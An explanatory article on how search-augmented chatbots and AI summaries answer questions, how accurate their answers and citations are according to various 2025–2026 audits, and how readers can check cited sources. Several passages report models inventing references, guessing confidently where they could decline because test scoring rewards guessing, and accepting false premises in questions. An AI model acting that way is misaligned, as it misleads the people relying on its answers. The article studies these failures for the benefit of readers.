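# Using chatbots in place of web search: how accurate the answers and their sources are, and how to check them

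## How a chatbot answers a question and where the answer can fail

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in prose. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Many people now ask chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine, and search engines themselves show a machine-written answer above their links. These answers usually read well and often link to sources, but they can still be wrong. To check an answer, a reader needs some idea of how the system produced it.

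### From a list of pages to a written answer

A search engine returns a list of pages ranked by estimated relevance. The reader picks a result, sees who published it, reads it, and perhaps compares it with another. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article on the first systems that wrote answers from search results, illustrates the change with a query about replacing a flat tyre. Instead of several websites, the new systems return a single fluent, footnoted set of instructions. The system now picks and compares the pages, and the reader cannot see how it does so.

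Sometimes the system answers without consulting any pages. This closed-book answer comes entirely from what the model learned in training, and the training text stops at a fixed date. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. It produces references the same way, so when a closed-book answer ends with an author, a title and a year, the model has predicted what a fitting reference would look like instead of copying one from a catalogue.

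A search-augmented chatbot retrieves web pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model then writes the answer. An AI summary, such as Google's AI Overviews, is the same kind of product shown at the top of a results page. Google's *AI features and your website* describes AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated topic and a starting point for exploring the links below. A deep research agent searches in many steps and writes a long report with many citations.

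Closed-book and search-augmented answers can be hard to tell apart. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question seems to call for current information, so a user can get a closed-book answer to one question and a search-augmented answer to the next. Links are the visible sign of a search, but OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says only that search-augmented responses "may include citations".

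### The steps of a search-augmented answer

Google's documentation for software developers uses the question of who won Euro 2024, the European men's football championship, to show how its Gemini models answer. The model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If it determines that a search would not, it answers from its training text alone, and the answer can be wrong because the fact may have changed since that text ended.

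If the model decides to search, it rewrites the question as one or more search queries. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the first results, the narrower "CHS-114 conference 2025". It may also use what it has stored about the user. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. This step fails when the query doesn't match what the user wanted, and the chatbot can then answer the wrong question even if every later step works. For example, the vegan may be booking for guests who eat meat, or the researcher may need results from 2026.

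The next step is retrieval. According to Google's guide for website owners, AI Overviews find pages through the company's ordinary ranking systems, running several related queries at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The AI summary therefore shares the weaknesses of ordinary search, since it cannot use pages missing from the index and can use outdated pages that still rank well.

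The system then selects which pages, and often which passages, to put in the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. The context also includes earlier messages and replies, so a mistake made early in the conversation remains there. Selection can favour bad sources. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as saying that human testers noticed its early research agents consistently chose content farms designed to rank well in search engines over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. Selection can also leave out the relevant part of a good source. In *HALLUHARD*, a test of how often chatbots make claims that their sources do not support, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that models could not open PDF files directly from the links they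 retrieved, although many research papers are available mainly as PDFs.

The model then writes the answer. It can draw on both the selected passages and what it learned in training, and the finished text doesn't show which sentence came from where. Nelson Liu, the computer scientist whose study the Stanford article reports, found that the systems of 2023 did fairly well when they could copy from one page but had trouble combining several. They could produce a fluent statement that no retrieved page contained. In that study, the statements that looked most convincing were less likely to be supported than the clumsy ones, which the systems had often pieced together from sentences on the pages. The systems have changed a great deal since then, but they still draw on both retrieved pages and training, so fluent writing is not evidence that a sentence came from a page.

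The last step attaches the citations. In Google's example, the answer's first sentence reads "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", and an annotation links characters 0 to 56 of the text to an Al Jazeera page. This kind of citation covers a stretch of text that can contain several facts, here the winner, the opponent and the score, and the page might confirm only two of them. In Anthropic's research system, a separate program called the CitationAgent searches the report and the collected documents for places where citations belong after the research has ended. Because the citations are added afterwards, a statement that came from the model's training can be linked to a page that is merely about the same subject.

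### Why the model does not just decline

A chatbot with poor search results, or none, can write a specific falsehood when it could say "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain does use the initials. In an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

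Their explanation has two parts. One concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it well enough to make almost no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern: a model that has not met the date cannot work it out. The authors turn this into an inequality by way of a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them wrong ones drawn at random, and use the probability that the model gives each statement to sort them into valid and invalid. Then

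error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of wrong ones) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, a quantity that ordinary pretraining keeps small. Suppose the birthday is missing from the training text, and leave "I don't know" aside for a moment. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones. A model that spreads its bets evenly sorts no better than a coin, so its sorting error is one half, δ is zero, and the bound comes to 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. That is also how often a blind guess among 365 dates misses.

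To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and his co-authors borrow an idea from Alan Turing: in a large sample, the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. People also mention published works many times, so the theory gives little reason to expect errors in references, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. The researchers suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

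The inequality applies only to models fresh from pretraining. Later training could teach a model to decline, and the second part of the explanation covers why it often doesn't. Developers compare models on standard tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 and declining scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for declining.

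OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how this affects a ranking. Two OpenAI models from that year scored as follows on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, which is the figure usually reported. It answered about 87 more questions correctly than the other model, but also about 2,120 more incorrectly. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini falls behind, with −51 points per hundred questions compared with −4 for the other model.

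Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t, so a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Adding "answer only if you are sure" to a question should therefore help somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The experiment also shows how the usual scoring by accuracy alone discourages caution. When Gemini 3 Pro had to answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed, its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

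It is hard to dispute that the scoring rewards guessing. It is less clear how much of the models' guessing this incentive causes, because this experiment changed the questions but not the models' training. The incentive remains even when a model can search, because a guess still scores better than a refusal if the search finds nothing decisive.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and her co-authors found that models tended to decline questions about invented items and to give wrong answers about real but obscure ones. The subject area made little difference. Their test had 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven categories. In art and in research, they used the same question templates for both kinds of item. The real items were works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The invented ones included a painting called "Fragments of the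 Lost Meridian" by a nonexistent artist.

Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title leaves no trace in the training text, while an obscure real one leaves enough to prompt a guess but too little to make it correct. This hypothesis agrees with the birthday argument. It also suggests a limit to the popular test of asking a chatbot about a made-up book, because a refusal reveals little about how the chatbot will handle a real book that few people have read. Extra reasoning before the answer doesn't reliably help either. GPT-5.2 declined more often with its reasoning mode on, but the DeepSeek models declined less often.

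### Four questions to put to an answer

Kalai's group uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, while Fan's group uses it for any claim whose citation fails, even if the claim is true. Error rates based on these two definitions can't be compared. It is safer to ask separately whether the answer is true, whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is trustworthy.

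The unit for all four is the atomic claim, the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. A claim is supported if the cited source states or plainly implies it, whether or not it is true. In a reference failure, the source does not exist or the answer identifies it wrongly. The worst case is a fabricated reference, a work or web address that never existed, as distinct from a stale link, which once worked and is now dead. In a content failure, the source exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. In an example from Fan's group, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

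Here is a short, made-up answer: "Spain won Euro 2024. It beat England in a final in Berlin that went to extra time. The title was Spain's fourth." These three sentences contain five atomic claims.

| Atomic claim | What the citation leads to | True? | Source exists? | Supports the claim? | Deserves belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain won | The organiser's report of the final | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
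| It beat England in the final | A newspaper article that never existed | Yes | No | – | – |
| The final was in Berlin | An anonymous forum post with the same statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The final went to extra time | A careful newspaper's report, which contains this slip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The title was Spain's fourth | The organiser's fixture list from before the tournament | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

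Two cells are empty because a source that does not exist can't support a claim or be trustworthy. Otherwise, the answer to one question does not settle another. Four of the five claims are true, but only one passes every test. A reader can discover that the article is missing by trying the links, that the fixture list does not support its claim by reading the pages, and that the forum post is a weak source by checking who wrote it. The claim about extra time passes all three checks, and the reader would need a second report of the match to find that it is false.

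## How often the answers are wrong, and how that compares with search

Published error rates for chatbots in 2025 and 2026 range from zero to 90%. Search results can mislead people too, so even a reliable error rate for chatbots would not show whether to use one instead of a search engine. Finding out which does worse requires testing both on the same questions.

### Chatbots and search results on the same questions

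NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes such a comparison, which the American public broadcaster ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one (roughly, "did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true (roughly, "why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

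NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access the 30 questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR entered the same questions into four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex) and kept the first page of links. It also kept the AI summaries from every engine except Yandex, which rarely produced any.

NPR graded each chatbot answer and AI summary on whether it corrected the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 45 of the 180 answers were muddled or complete failures.

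Because a page of links does not give an answer, NPR counted the first page of search results as a failure only if all the relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. For this comparison, it counted AI answers as failures only if they did not challenge the falsehood in any way. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search results, and the AI summaries failed more often. Among the summaries, Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed to debunk most of those they addressed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

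The rule for search was generous. A first page with nine links to the false story and one to a correction would pass, although a hurried reader might well click one of the nine. The chatbots still did better. But the comparison leaves out their muddled answers, some of which could mislead a hurried reader just as easily. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. It didn't add until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

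Google told NPR that it disagreed with the method, because many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and because people rarely ask such questions. The links do little for readers who read only the summary. The point about rarity is fair, because a test of fifteen pieces of propaganda, only in English, is little evidence of how well a chatbot explains a tax form. For rumours of this kind, though, the result supports the view of Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, that a chatbot with web search is a good place to start. Caulfield also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, because the second answer is usually better.

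### Same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested more ordinary news. On 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots about articles the BBC had published that day. They drew 25 questions a day from each of six regional services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. That made 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Each question was about a detail such as a figure, place or quotation, and had five answer choices.

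The six models answered an average of 88.1% of questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro at 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 90.4% and GPT-5 at 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. At these rates, someone using Gemini 3 Flash would get a wrong answer about once in 22 questions, and someone using GPT-5 about once in seven.

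The main test gave chatbots five options to choose from, which people asking about the news don't do. To measure how much the options helped, the researchers asked one day's questions in April 2026 both with and without them. Across 850 pairs of answers, the score fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without. The weakest model lost 22 percentage points and the strongest lost between 11 and 13. For open questions, an error rate of nearly three in ten is therefore a better guide than the 12% from the main test. With web search switched off, the models still picked the right option 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing, so background knowledge and clues in the options account for a good part of the multiple-choice score.

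Most of the errors began with the search. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it found a page on the same subject with different details. For example, according to a BBC Hindi article, Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One model answered 10% because it found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The test counts this as an error because it differs from the article, but the answer may not be false. A further 9.2% of the errors were correct findings in a format that the scoring program could not read. Together with the answers based on pages with different details, this means that as many as two-fifths of the recorded errors might not be false statements.

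Other features of the test probably make the chatbots look better than they are. The BBC is prominent on the web and other outlets often repeat its facts, so Suzgun and colleagues expect lower scores on less prominent sources. The Hindi results support this: the average score was 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services, and every model did worst in Hindi. The models could read Hindi well enough, but they often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from English pages instead. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study by two of its authors, adds that all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made the chatbots rely more on English pages.

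A fact-checking experiment also suggests that retrieval is the weak step. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes giving models claims to judge, along with summaries of articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The summaries raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A search engine can also return the wrong page when it cannot find the right one. But if a reader asks about a Hindi article and sees an English shipping site in a list of links, the site looks out of place, and the reader may try again. The chatbot turns the same site into a direct answer, so the reader has no reason to suspect a substitution unless they open the source.

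### AI Overviews on short factual questions

AI summaries did worst in the comparison with search, but they do much better on questions with one short answer. Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, on which the two OpenAI models in the previous section got fewer than a quarter of the questions right without searching. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that the Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3. The comparison with the OpenAI models is rough because the models differ, but web access evidently makes a very large difference on obscure facts.

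Webb (2026) describes the automated test in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the Overview and converted the image to text. GPT-5 then compared the answer with the answer key. Oumi kept only Overviews whose cited passages it could locate, which left 1,609 for the February result. Only 158 questions gave usable Overviews in both rounds. Accuracy on those questions rose from 89% to 94%, so the improvement seems real, though its size is uncertain.

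"Correct" here applies only to the fact the question asked for. When asked how old the baseball player Dick Drago was when he died, Google gave the right age but the wrong date of death. An Overview like that can count as correct and still contain a false atomic claim. More than half of the correct February answers had links that did not fully support them.

Google said the study had "serious holes". It argued that SimpleQA has errors in its answer key and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has checked answers. An error in the key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, which matters when the measured error rate is only 9%. But Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by at most about three percentage points. Even if the full three points counted in Google's favour, about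 6% of the answers would still be wrong.

The other objection is that SimpleQA questions are deliberately difficult, so the error rate may not apply to everyday searches. Many of those are easier, and others have no single right answer. Search Engine Land applied the error rate to Google's five trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate holds only if every search produces an Overview, which is not the case, and if everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions, which Google disputes.

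### Voting rules and public services

A wrong answer about a voting deadline can keep someone from voting. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 the researchers asked the models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states, with web search on. They checked whether each answer matched official sources and whether a voter could safely act on it.

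In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something important, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity, while 6% were out of date and 6% were simply wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%. When the researchers asked in Spanish, the average fell from 71% to 55%. They chose states partly because the rules there had changed or might soon change, so the results probably overstate how often chatbots' answers fall short in the country as a whole.

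More recently, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) tested seven AI products, including AI Overviews, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete. It covered close races for Congress and state governor. In a sample from October 2026, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. Of the answers on voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

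At the low end, *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American pro-democracy group States United, found no factual errors in its second round of tests, in early 2026. A few months earlier, the error rates had been 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. The tests used routine questions about registration, polling places and election dates. Many answers were still incomplete, often because they did not direct voters to the state's election website, and an incomplete answer can leave someone without the document they need at the polling station.

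Search has a clear advantage for questions like these because a search engine can usually put the official page one click away. The chatbot can at best repeat that page accurately. It may help a voter work out which rule applies, but the date and the list of accepted documents should come from the election office.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, looked at what happens when a model answers questions about public services from training alone. They built 22,066 questions and reference answers from gov.uk, the British government's website, covering subjects such as benefits, taxes and immigration. They then tested 11 models on part of the set. Another program split each answer into atomic claims and checked them against the reference answer. The score combines two shares:

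precision = supported claims ÷ claims in the model's answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, with a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference answer contains 10 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, precision is 0.75 (9 of 12), recall is 0.9 (9 of 10) and the score is about 0.82. A true claim that the reference answer omits counts against the model, so the score is not the share of claims that are true.

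Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but scores varied widely from answer to answer. ChatGPT 5.2 had an average of 0.81 and a median of 0.96, so at least half of its answers were nearly perfect by this measure, and the weaker half averaged no more than about 0.66. A user who tries a few questions and gets excellent answers could easily miss the weaker ones. The models almost never declined to answer (the highest rate was 1.37%, for Kimi K2), so a confident reply did not mean the question was easy. Majithia and colleagues used a small model as the judge and a machine-written answer key, so small differences between models mean little.

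### Health and consumer rights

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of health answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". That is a high rate for advice that someone may follow the same day. The rating applies to the whole answer, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of wrong facts in a news test.

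The British consumer organisation Which? found that chatbots made mistakes about everyday legal rights. Copilot wrongly told users that they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. Meta's chatbot got both the time limits and the amounts of flight-delay compensation wrong. ChatGPT stated that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, although British residents who do not need a visa do not need insurance either. Each of these answers left out the conditions under which a rule applies. These examples do not give an error rate for legal questions, but they show that an answer about the law is worth checking when it contains the word "always".

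### Why the rates run from zero to 90%

Much of the disagreement comes from what the testers count as a failure. The 90% figure is from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on politics, the economy, health and other news. An answer about the American midterm elections failed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, and 90% failed. The share with a factual error was much smaller, at nearly 36% for election questions according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and about 30% across all subjects.

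People who repeat the figure often leave out these distinctions. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, concluded from the study that chatbots get fact-checking wrong "nearly every time". A study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, has been simplified in the same way. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes a test with 22 public media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages, and reports that about 45% of the answers contained errors. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45% is the share with any significant problem. Sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers and accuracy problems 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, but Tech Brew (2025) notes that 72% of its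 answers had a sourcing problem, which included giving no source at all.

Answer length also affects the results, because Forum AI fails an answer for a single wrong fact anywhere in it, while Oumi checks only the fact that the question asked for. If a chatbot gets 98% of its claims right and its errors are independent, an answer with one claim is wrong 2% of the time, but an answer with 20 claims contains at least one error 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). A chatbot could therefore do well on Oumi's test and badly on Forum AI's even if its individual claims were equally accurate in both.

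The choice of questions has just as large an effect. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time on a test built entirely from false claims in circulation. That figure is a useful measure of how chatbots handle misinformation, but not of how often their answers to ordinary news questions are false, because most of those questions don't involve a false claim.

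| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Routine voting questions | A factual error | 0% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Popular searches about elections | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Webb, February 2026 | SimpleQA | A wrong answer to the question | 9% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Same-day news, five options | A wrong choice | 12% |
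| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News | An accuracy problem | 20% |
| NPR, July 2026 | State-spread falsehoods | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | Same-day news, no options | A wrong answer | About 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Midterm elections | An error, a partisan lean or a state-controlled source | 90% |

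Testers also access the models in different ways. Companies offer developers a direct connection to their models, called an API, which may lack the instructions and safeguards of the public app. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six models, while States United, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI tool that accompanies Google Search. OpenAI and Google both criticized the way a trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, accessed their models. From February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before it published its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI objected that the API is not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that the trial had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims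 when Google retested them on the Gemini website.

Google's retest is inconclusive because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the charity's articles were already online for Gemini to find. A fair test would put the same questions to the app and the API at the same time. Full Fact's count of 39 errors also can't be converted into an error rate without the total number of answers.

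Model age explains some of the remaining spread. Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* recounts that half the answers five models gave to election questions in early 2024 were inaccurate. On an earlier test of current news, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, compared with roughly 95% for the leaders on the BBC questions. But progress has not been steady on every kind of question. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35% in a year. The 13.9% on voting logistics in Gardner's October 2026 sample, the latest evidence in the table, is a reason not to assume that newer systems have solved the problem.

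No audit gives a dependable ranking of the chatbots. GPT-5 was the least accurate of the leading models on BBC news, but ChatGPT was the most accurate in Forum AI's test, with an error in about 9% of its answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Gemini led on BBC news but came last in the EBU and BBC study. The audits used different chatbot versions, questions and scoring.

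### When error is most likely

A chatbot with web search is a reasonable substitute for a list of links when many reliable pages agree on the answer, or when fact-checkers have already checked a rumour. It works less well when the question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about American and Canadian news, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but still answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

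This seems to conflict with the voting study, where no model endorsed more than 4% of the misleading claims in English. The results probably differ because those claims concerned familiar controversies, such as voting by noncitizens, that journalists and officials have answered many times, while nobody has published a correction of a detail that one user has just misremembered. It is therefore safer to ask whether something happened before asking why, and to leave out any detail the question does not need.

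Chatbots are also weak on rules that have changed recently or differ from place to place. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on 22 questions that the charity asked several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In the American voting study, 20% of DeepSeek's English answers relied on past elections, and Meta's model twice gave the date of the 2026 election as 4 November, a day late. For such questions, the reader should name the place and date in the question and then open the official page. A chatbot may also answer a question about local events from a page about somewhere else, particularly in languages with fewer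 well-indexed pages, so these answers need similar care.

Precise figures can look especially trustworthy and still be wrong. In Forum AI's test, 43% of Claude's answers about finance and markets contained an error, as did 37% of Grok's. Typical mistakes were a share price off by a few dollars, a market date off by a day, or a return since January presented as a return over twelve months. Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums for 2026 at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. None of these numbers looks odd on its own, so anyone who needs a figure should copy it from the original table.

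Chatbots are also bad at judging pictures from breaking news. Most of the 39 errors in Full Fact's trial involved fake or mislabelled images and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real, and Grok described a fire near Glasgow's main railway station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. OpenAI pointed out that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image files, which may have made the task harder. Several answers improved over time. All three chatbots corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, but two Gemini models still said a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was real after the fact check was online.

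## Checking that the cited source exists

It makes sense to check first that the cited source exists, because this needs only a browser, while judging whether the answer is true usually requires some knowledge of the subject.

### Checking a web link

The first step is to open the link. If the page has the title and publisher that the answer gave, the source exists. If the browser shows an error such as "404 Not Found", the page may have moved, gone offline or never existed. Some websites redirect wrong addresses to their front page without showing an error, so a page that loads may not be the cited one. A paywall or a request to confirm that the visitor is human proves only that the website works.

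If the right page does not appear, searching the web for its exact title in quotation marks may find the article at another address, in which case the source is real and only the link is wrong. If that finds nothing, searching again without the quotation marks and with the author or publisher added may help, because chatbots sometimes alter titles. If the answer gives no title, the web address often contains one.

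Finally, the reader can paste the dead address into the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy means that the link is stale, and the reader can use the copy instead. If there is no copy and the search found nothing either, the reader can reasonably treat the reference as fabricated and look for another source. The missing copy isn't proof, because the archive has gaps. A stray bracket or full stop at the end of an address can also break a working link.

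### An early test of AI search

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes how Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the sources of news excerpts. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results, so an ordinary search would have solved every task.

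Fortune (2025) reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. According to GovTech, Perplexity was wrong on 37% of queries, ChatGPT Search on 67% and Grok 3 on 94%. Search Engine Land reported that Gemini and Grok 3 each gave invented or dead web addresses most of the time, and TechStory put the figure for Grok 3 at 154 of 200.

These numbers are now a baseline at best. The companies have since replaced the models several times. The task was also unusual because the tools had to find one particular article, while a tool answering an ordinary question can cite any suitable page it finds. The figures also don't separate links that had stopped working from links that never worked.

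### How many links are dead or fabricated

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an attempt to tell stale links from fabricated ones. A program opened each link and, if it got an error, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine. It classified the dead link as stale if it found a copy and as fabricated if it didn't.

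Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, along with reports that other researchers had already collected from 23 systems. Rao's team analysed the reports from ten of these systems, all from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The second, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields, and the team put these to three newer models.

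The paper's abstract gives 53,090 links for the ten DRBench systems, but the rows in its table add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all the DRBench systems with usable links, because an appendix uses it for links "across all models". The percentages below are based on the smaller number.

| System | Links | Dead | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
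| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
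| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

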